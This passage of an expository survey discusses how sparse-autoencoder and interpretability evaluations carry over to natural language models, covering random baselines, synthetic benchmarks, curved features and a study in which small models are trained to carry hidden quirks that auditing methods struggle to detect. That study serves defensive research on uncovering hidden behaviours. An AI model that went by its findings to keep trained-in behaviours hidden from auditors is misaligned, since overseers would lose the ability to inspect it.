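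Korznikov and colleagues set a harder test by making only part of the SAE random and training the rest. A *frozen decoder* has random directions that never change, while its encoder learns when to use them. A *frozen encoder* reads activations along random directions, while its thresholds and decoder learn. In a *soft-frozen decoder*, the directions can move during training but must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting points. These are the results for BatchTopK SAEs with 73,728 entries on a middle layer of Gemma-2-2B:

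| SAE | Explained variance | Sparse probing, 1 feature | Causal editing (RAVEL) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The paper's summary says that the random baselines match trained SAEs on interpretability (0.87 against 0.90), probing (0.69 against 0.72) and causal editing (0.73 against 0.72). These figures don't all come from the same baseline: the probing score comes from the frozen decoder, which is much worse at editing, and the editing score comes from the soft-frozen decoder, which is worse at probing. The frozen decoder in the table also had some information about the model, because the researchers drew its directions from a distribution with the same covariance as real activations.

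The soft-frozen decoder leaves room for the SAE to learn a good deal about real features. Since $0.8^2 + 0.6^2 = 1$, a direction of length one can consist of 0.8 times its random start plus 0.6 times any direction at right angles to it. It can therefore reach a similarity of 0.6 with a real feature, whereas two random directions in this model's 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the chance of a given feature having a similarity of at least 0.8 with any starting direction is below $10^{-315}$, which rules out close matches but not partial ones.

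A stricter limit is a better test of how much learning a good score requires. When the researchers raised the minimum similarity to 0.95, which limits the learned part to 0.31, the editing score fell to 0.68 and the probing score to 0.64. Both are still fairly close to the trained SAE's 0.72.

Overall, though, the partly random SAEs did worse than "match" implies. In 30 comparisons on three layers of two models, the trained SAEs were significantly better at probing in 21, at editing in 20 and on explained variance in all 30. Each SAE had only three training runs, so the non-significant results are weak evidence that there was no gap. The editing test was also uninformative on two of the three layers, because every SAE, trained or partly random, scored between 0.48 and 0.53, which is about what an edit with no effect would score.

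One possible explanation for the results on the first layer is Korznikov and colleagues' suggestion that an SAE can reduce its error mostly by making small adjustments to a large random dictionary. In one run, explained variance reached 0.80 after 5% of training, compared with 0.86 at the end, while most directions were still close to where they started. This explanation fits other evidence on SAEs trained from different random starts. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2026) found that they overlapped by only 30% for a dictionary of 131,000 entries.

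### SAEs on random transformers

The frozen baselines test whether the SAE's training affects a metric. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested whether the *language model's* training does, in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They trained ordinary SAEs on versions of the Pythia models (70 million to 6.9 billion parameters) with random weights. In one version, they replaced every weight matrix with random numbers of the same mean and variance. In another, they did the same but kept the original token embeddings. A third used the models as they were before training began. As a control, they fed a trained model a new random vector every time a token occurred, so no token had a consistent representation.

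A language model then described 100 features from each SAE and used each description to judge which tokens activate the feature. In the largest model, the scores for trained and random versions overlapped, while the control was close to chance. In the smallest models, the random versions scored noticeably lower than the trained ones.

Random networks can give interpretable features because their *input* is already structured. Suppose the input to a layer is a sparse sum of directions $Dz$, where the columns of $D$ are the directions and $z$ holds their strengths. Multiplying by a random matrix $W$ gives

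$$W(Dz) = (WD)z,$$

which is a sum of new directions with exactly the same strengths. An SAE could recover $z$ after this step as it could before, although the network has computed nothing of interest. Real transformers also contain nonlinear steps, but in small experiments Heap and colleagues found that a random nonlinear network preserved this kind of structure and could even make its input look sparser.

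The features differed, however. For each feature, the researchers calculated the entropy of its activity across tokens. A feature active only on the word "span" has an entropy of zero, and one equally active on eight tokens has an entropy of three bits. In trained models, the entropy rose from layer to layer, as one would expect if later features represented more abstract things. In random models, it did not rise this way and was usually lower, so most features responded to only one or a few tokens. Such features are very easy to describe, which is why they get good interpretability scores.

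SAE researchers made a similar point when the paper came out. In the forum discussion *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*, one commenter blamed the evaluation methods and predicted that features from random networks would be of much lower quality than those from real language models. Another noted that Anthropic had tried SAEs on a random one-layer model in 2023. Its researchers found many single-token features but could not make much sense of the others, and concluded that training gives activations a richer structure than the text alone would. A third commenter was not surprised by the new result, because they thought SAEs learn features of the data rather than of the model.

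That last reply is more damaging to SAEs than the first two. If it is right, a feature found in a trained model may also describe the text and reveal little about what the model does with it. Finding more abstract features in a trained model doesn't rule this out, because text has abstract regularities too.

### What a matched baseline implies

A score is evidence that an SAE has learned a model's features only if an SAE without those features would probably score lower. When a partly random SAE gets 0.87 for interpretability, a trained SAE's score of 0.90 does little to show that training found anything real, but it doesn't show that the trained features are meaningless either. The likely problem is that the test is too easy, as it would be if students who hadn't studied for an exam scored 87% and those who had scored 90%. Korznikov and colleagues describe their findings as "not a verdict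 against SAEs as a paradigm", and Heap and colleagues say that SAEs may well capture more from trained models than from random ones.

Tests with known variables support this reading. In the chess experiments, which used the same kind of control, SAEs on a random network had much lower coverage than SAEs on the trained network. Heap and colleagues caution that chess differs from language. Many concepts in text are rare and closely tied to particular words, and a random network passes on information about those words, while a useful chess concept such as a fork need not be rare.

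For new SAE designs, Korznikov and colleagues recommend training all three frozen baselines on the same data, repeating the runs with several seeds, and reporting the gap between the SAE and the baselines separately for each metric. This gap can be informative even when the raw score isn't. In SAEBench, probes on the model's own activation entries scored 0.65 on the layer where a single feature of a trained SAE scores about 0.72. The SAE therefore adds about 0.07, and the difference of 0.03 between the trained SAE and the frozen decoder is almost half of that.

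## Whether results in controlled settings carry over to natural models

Researchers test methods on planted directions and bracket languages mainly to learn about natural models. They may argue from a method's success in a controlled setting, from its failure there, or from the setting's resemblance to a natural model. Each argument needs a premise that the known ground truth can't establish.

### The argument from success

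If an SAE design finds planted features, it seems likely to find real ones. Written out, the argument is:

1. The method succeeds in a controlled setting.
2. Its success there depends only on certain conditions.
3. Natural models meet those conditions.
4. The method will therefore succeed on natural models.

Researchers can use ground truth to tell that a method succeeded, but to find out what its success depends on, they have to change the setting until the method stops working. TopK recovered almost all planted features when they were equally common but fewer than half when their frequencies were long-tailed, so its success depended on the frequencies. ConSDL succeeded with both kinds of frequencies, but the features were always independent and the dictionary was always large enough to hold them all, so it might fail without those conditions.

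Natural models may differ from the test settings in at least five ways:

| Condition | Controlled settings | Natural models |
|---|---|---|
| Linearity | Planted features are single directions | Some features need two or more dimensions |
| Frequencies | The experimenter chooses them | Probably long-tailed, but nobody has measured them |
| Correlations | None, or simple random patterns and family trees | They follow grammar, topics and facts about the world |
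| Number of features | At most 16,384 in the tests described here | Unknown |
| List of concepts | Complete for planted features, chosen by the tester for games | Incomplete |

Some of these differences may not matter. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso varied the number of random factors behind their correlations from 1 to 100, the results hardly changed. But when they made the strengths of features much more variable, the classic L1 design, which has the lowest MCC on the standard benchmark, had the highest, and they don't know why. They also say they don't know how to set the number of features, the correlations, the hierarchy or the amount of superposition to match a language model. So nobody knows which ranking of designs applies to natural models.

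The missing list of concepts is a different kind of problem because it affects how testers interpret the results. Discarding unmatched features would improve a dictionary in the synthetic test, where every unmatched feature is a mistake, but could remove real features from a natural model's dictionary.

A result may not even carry over from one kind of text to another in the same model. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) cites a refusal feature that researchers found using chat-formatted data. The feature failed to generalise to ordinary web text.

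### The same behaviour, trained in different ways

Model organisms are language models that researchers train to behave oddly to test whether interpretability methods uncover the behaviour. The researchers know what the training was meant to instil, but not how the model represents it. Several methods have done well on these models, which is one argument for expecting them to uncover behaviours that nobody intended.

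Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, tested whether the results depend on how a model acquired its behaviour. They trained 61 versions of two small models, OLMo2-1B and Gemma-3-1B, each with one of three harmless quirks. The quirks were treating eight false facts about baking cakes as true, favouring Italian food, and bringing up submarines whenever the topic was military.

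Researchers usually create such a quirk by fine-tuning a finished model on example conversations or on documents that contain the quirk. Less often, they use preference training, in which the model learns from pairs of better and worse answers. Szablewski and colleagues used all three methods, each with and without an equal amount of unrelated data, which made six variants. They also developed a seventh, integrated training, which repeats OLMo's preference training with part of the original data altered. This is meant to resemble how a quirk might arise in ordinary training.

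A model that shows its quirk more often is easier to diagnose, so the researchers adjusted the training until the versions of each quirk showed it about equally often. On new prompts, almost all versions were within six percentage points of the integrated version. The quirks appeared where they shouldn't in only 0.14% of responses on average.

The main tests used four methods. An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. Steering adds the average difference between the altered and original models' activations, and the resulting text is then checked for the quirk. The logit lens and the Jacobian lens translate activations into likely words. The main results exclude SAEs, which were also tested but gave too little valid signal.

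Scores varied widely between models that behaved alike. The training method that made a quirk easiest to find differed from quirk to quirk, and sometimes between OLMo and Gemma. Integrated training produced the lowest or second-lowest scores for activation oracles and steering in essentially every comparison. Adding unrelated data, which earlier work had found to hide a quirk, had no consistent effect. In eight comparisons using activation oracles on OLMo, it lowered accuracy in two, raised it in two and barely changed it in four. Training on the same data in a different order made little difference, so chance probably doesn't explain the differences in scores. But the researchers checked this only for the cake facts, which were hard to detect in most versions.

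They also trained 96 "students" on the outputs of models that already had a quirk. Each student started from a different base model than its teacher. Activation oracles identified the quirks much less often in students:

| How the model acquired its quirk | Quirk identified |
|---|---|
| Direct training, average over all methods | 41.1% |
| Integrated training | 10.8% |
| From a teacher trained on conversations | 28.9% |
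| From a teacher trained on documents | 21.7% |
| From a teacher trained on preferences | 5.6% |

Szablewski and colleagues suggest that the unnatural style of fine-tuning data leaves a trace that makes the quirk easier to find. A student model doesn't inherit this trace, because it is trained only on the teacher's ordinary-sounding answers. This is plausible because the oracles read activations from prompts unrelated to the quirk, so they could succeed only if training had left some sign of it in those activations. A behaviour that develops in ordinary training may leave no such sign.

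The study is good evidence against generalising from models built in one way, but weaker evidence about how detectable natural behaviours are, because integrated training changes only one stage of development, the models are small and the quirks are harmless. It also tests methods for uncovering behaviours, not for recovering features. Still, the two Othello models suggest the same problem, since only one of them could keep track of the board in unfamiliar games.

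Szablewski and colleagues recommend testing each method on models built in several ways, including student models, and reporting how often each model shows its quirk. They also warn that the best results generally required access to the original model for comparison. Many real models have no original to compare against.

### The argument from failure

A failure in an easy setting can seem more informative than a success. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso argue roughly as follows:

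1. Current SAE designs fail on activations that satisfy the linear representation hypothesis by construction.
2. Natural models are at least as difficult in every way that matters.
3. These designs will therefore fail on natural models too.

Natural models are certainly no easier as far as linearity is concerned. But a setting can be easy in one respect and hard in another, and SynthSAEBench may be unusually crowded. For $N$ random directions in $D$ dimensions, a direction's nearest neighbour has a similarity of about

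$$\sqrt{\frac{2 \ln N}{D}}.$$

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso leave out the 2, but their measured value of 0.15 fits the formula only if the 2 is included. They estimate that the overlap is roughly what a billion features would cause in Gemma-2-2B, which has 2,304 dimensions. The overlap would be smaller in wider models. In 6,000 dimensions, even ten trillion random directions would have a nearest-neighbour similarity below 0.1.

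Overlap also does harm only when several features are active at once. By the measure from sparse recovery theory, $k \ln(n/k)$ for $k$ active features out of $n$, the benchmark's 34 active features need about 210 of its 768 dimensions, or 27%. A billion features in Gemma-2-2B would need 23% of the dimensions if 30 were active at once, but 70% if 100 were. Nobody knows how many are active at once in natural activations, so these could be more or less crowded than the synthetic ones.

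The random directions may also make the benchmark harder. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso spread the directions apart slightly, but their procedure treats every pair alike. A trained network could do better by separating the features that often appear together, because only those interfere with each other. It might instead give related features similar directions, which would make them harder to tell apart.

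The high scores of supervised probes show that the synthetic task is possible, but not that it is easier than the natural one. Failure is also a matter of degree, since an F1 of 0.88 is disappointing for a benchmark with ideal features but might be good enough for some purposes. Newer encoders have matched the probes, so the argument applies at most to the designs that scored badly.

The benchmark shows that SAEs can do badly even when the features are perfectly linear. This weakens a common defence of SAEs, that they do badly on language models because real features aren't linear. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso conclude that the bottleneck lies in the SAEs and their training, not in the linear representation hypothesis. That doesn't follow, because in a natural model the SAEs could be flawed and the features could also be nonlinear.

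### Features that need more than one dimension

Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, define the kind of feature that SynthSAEBench leaves out. They start from a feature with several coordinates and ask whether some rotation and shift can split it into simpler parts, $a$ and $b$. The feature is reducible if the parts are statistically independent, so that

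$$p(a,b) = p(a)\,p(b),$$

or if they are never active together. Latitude and longitude might be independent, and a dog has only one breed. A circle fails both tests. Knowing a point's horizontal position leaves at most two possible vertical positions, and both coordinates are nonzero almost everywhere.

Engels and colleagues looked for such features by grouping SAE features with similar directions and rebuilding the activations from one group at a time. In GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, days of the week and months of the year appeared in order around circles. Interventions gave evidence that Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B use these circles to compute, for example, which day comes two days after Monday. Each circle still lies in a plane, so these features are linear in a broader sense.

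An SAE can represent a circle in a way that F1 and MCC don't reveal. Suppose the seven days are evenly spaced around a circle of radius 1. Four dictionary entries, pointing up, down, left and right, can reconstruct every day perfectly, with an average total strength of 1.27. Using one entry per day is just as accurate but has a total strength of 1, so the sparsity penalty favours seven separate entries. A tester who looks for a "Monday" feature will find one with an F1 of 1, but that score doesn't show that Monday comes between Sunday and Tuesday. Comparing directions with MCC wouldn't help either, because the true feature is a plane rather than a direction.

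*Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) planted circles and other curved shapes in 128 dimensions and trained SAEs with 512 entries. The SAEs represented the shapes most compactly when about four entries were active. When fewer were active, unrelated groups of entries each covered part of a shape. When many more were active, some were redundant at every point. SAEs trained on a natural model also fragmented curved features.

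Bhalla and colleagues argue that this explains several known weaknesses of SAEs. Two training runs may divide the same curve differently, and changing one feature may push the activation off the curve. They attribute many negative findings to the assumption that every feature is a direction, whereas Chanin and Garriga-Alonso blame the SAEs. Both explanations could be right, since each group got poor results in a synthetic setting that either lacked the other group's problem or did not test for it separately.

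Researchers also disagree about how curved the natural features are. Engels and colleagues reported that the weekday circle reflects continuous time, with "early" and "late" shifting a day towards its neighbours. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, found that the representation behaves more like seven separate points. When they moved an early-layer activation of Llama-3.1-8B steadily around the circle, the output changed little near each day and quickly between days. When they moved a late-layer activation, the output changed more smoothly, probably because late layers represent the upcoming output more than the day itself.

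They also checked whether any representations fall between neighbouring days on the circle. Giving a time of day shifted the representation by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Irrelevant phrases such as "very rainy" caused shifts of a similar size. Moving the activation halfway to the next day barely changed the hour the model predicted, but moving it along a direction outside the circle changed the prediction by one to two hours. The days also formed seven clusters in ordinary web text, with nothing between them.

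To represent weekdays realistically, a synthetic model might need seven mutually exclusive features whose directions form a circle. SynthSAEBench has mutually exclusive features, but it gives them random directions. Other concepts, such as colour or temperature, may be continuous, and each would need its own test.

### The argument from resemblance

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also defend their benchmark by pointing to five patterns that it shares with SAEs on language models. Matryoshka SAEs have good features despite poor reconstruction, and Matching Pursuit SAEs have the reverse. SAE features detect concepts less well than supervised probes. A higher L0 improves recall and lowers precision. BatchTopK and JumpReLU perform about equally well. They conclude that results on the benchmark transfer to natural models. The argument has this form:

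1. The synthetic setting reproduces patterns seen in natural models.
2. The patterns have the same causes in both.
3. Other results that depend on those causes will therefore also agree.

A pattern found in both controlled settings and natural models is stronger evidence that results carry over if it would be unlikely to appear in two unrelated settings. The trade-off between precision and recall would appear on almost any data, and probes trained with labels will usually beat features learned without them. The results for Matryoshka and Matching Pursuit are more distinctive, but some of the evidence on language models came from metrics that Chanin's later audit found unreliable, and Korznikov and colleagues ranked Matryoshka last on the same synthetic benchmark.

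Chanin and Garriga-Alonso report that the main patterns held when they changed the correlations, frequencies and hierarchy. This makes the patterns more trustworthy as facts about SAEs, but it weakens the argument from resemblance, because a pattern that appears at every setting isn't evidence that the standard setting is closest to a language model.

Different causes can also produce the same pattern. For example, SAEs trained from different random initializations share few features. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that training makes only small adjustments to a large random dictionary, while Bhalla and colleagues suggest that the runs divide the same curved features in different ways. Comparing individual features can't distinguish these explanations. But if Bhalla and colleagues are right, groups of features from different runs should span the same subspaces, even where the individual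 features differ.

Similar geometry doesn't guarantee a similar mechanism. Gupta and colleagues cite work showing that a circle can arise from statistical regularities in the data and that a model can represent a cyclic concept as a circle without using the circle to compute its answer.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso acknowledge most of these limits. They say their benchmark's feature correlations and hierarchy are simplified, warn of "unknown unknowns" in real networks, and recommend using the benchmark alongside tests on language models. They also propose building synthetic models under several hypotheses about features, then checking which hypothesis leads SAEs to train as they do on language models. This would be a better use of the resemblance between synthetic and language models, because it could favor one hypothesis over another.

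### Predicting behaviour on unseen data

A finding can also fail to carry over to new inputs in the same model. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, tested whether a model's internals on familiar data predict what it will do on unfamiliar data. They trained 270 small transformers to classify strings of brackets. Two rules fit the training data equally well:

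| String | Equal numbers of "(" and ")" | Correctly nested | Where it appeared |
|---|---|---|---|
| (()) | yes | yes | Training |
| (() | no | no | Training |
|)( | yes | no | Test only |

All the models classified at least 99% of familiar strings correctly. On the test strings, most models followed one rule or the other, but a small group followed neither and accepted any string that began with "(". That shortcut gives the wrong answer for half of the invalid familiar strings, so these models couldn't have been using it there, and their behaviour on familiar strings didn't reveal it.

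Li and colleagues then looked at where each attention head attends at the end of a familiar string. They searched for heads that separate positions where more brackets have closed than opened, such as the third position in "())(", from all other positions. Models with at least one such head were more likely to follow the nesting rule on the test strings. This held separately for two-layer and three-layer models. One-layer models had no such heads and never learned the rule.

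Two types of head predicted the nesting rule, but one of them worked against it. The researchers tested this by forcing every head to spread its attention evenly. Models with heads that always attend to the badly nested positions then followed the rule less often, so those heads had supported it. Models with heads that switch their attention depending on how the string ends followed the rule more often.

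The same intervention lowered accuracy on familiar strings by only 0.6% on average, and its effects on familiar and unfamiliar strings were only weakly correlated (0.24). Running the causal test on familiar strings alone would therefore have revealed little about what the heads do on unfamiliar ones. In a second experiment, with 79 models that turn English statements into questions, an attention pattern again predicted which rule a model would apply, but removing the pattern left the model's behaviour essentially unchanged.

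Lee and colleagues want interpretability claims to be falsifiable, reproducible and predictive. These experiments show that a claim can predict behaviour well without describing its cause. But such predictions would be much harder to make for a natural model. Li and colleagues knew the candidate rules in advance and had hundreds of comparable models to check the link between attention and behaviour in. They acknowledge that neither may be available for real models.

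### Causal conditions for generalising

Joshi and colleagues use causal inference to set out what a claim needs before anyone should expect it to generalise. Researchers must first state exactly which quantity they want to know and which changes to the model would reveal it. They then need the right kind of evidence, because a correlation doesn't show what an intervention would do, and the average effect of an intervention doesn't show what would have happened in a particular case. When Joshi and colleagues reviewed 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers, about half could be read as stronger than their evidence.

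The evidence also has to rule out other explanations that fit equally well. Lee and colleagues imagine a translation model whose training data include male doctors but no female doctors and no other men. A neuron that makes the Spanish output masculine could represent "doctor" or "male". Both explanations predict the same results on similar text, but different results for a male nurse. Joshi and colleagues apply the same reasoning to tests on simpler tasks. Success on a simpler task supports a conclusion about the real task only if it rules out explanations that would work on the simpler task but fail on the real one.

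Joshi and colleagues suggest that steering may only require finding the subspace that contains a group of related concepts, whereas editing a single fact requires separating it from the others. A method could therefore be good enough for steering but not for editing single facts.

The last condition is transportability, which means that researchers can justify applying an effect found in one setting to another, given the known differences between them. In the simplest case, they can correct for the differences by reweighting. Suppose an SAE recovers 90% of common features and 10% of rare ones, and half of the planted features are common. It then recovers 50% overall. If only 5% of a natural model's features are common, the expected figure is

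$$0.05 \times 0.90 + 0.95 \times 0.10 = 0.14.$$

Correcting for frequency is valid only if no other difference between the controlled setting and the natural model affects recovery, or if researchers adjust for those differences too. Researchers also need to know how often the natural model's features occur, which they can't count without a list of those features.
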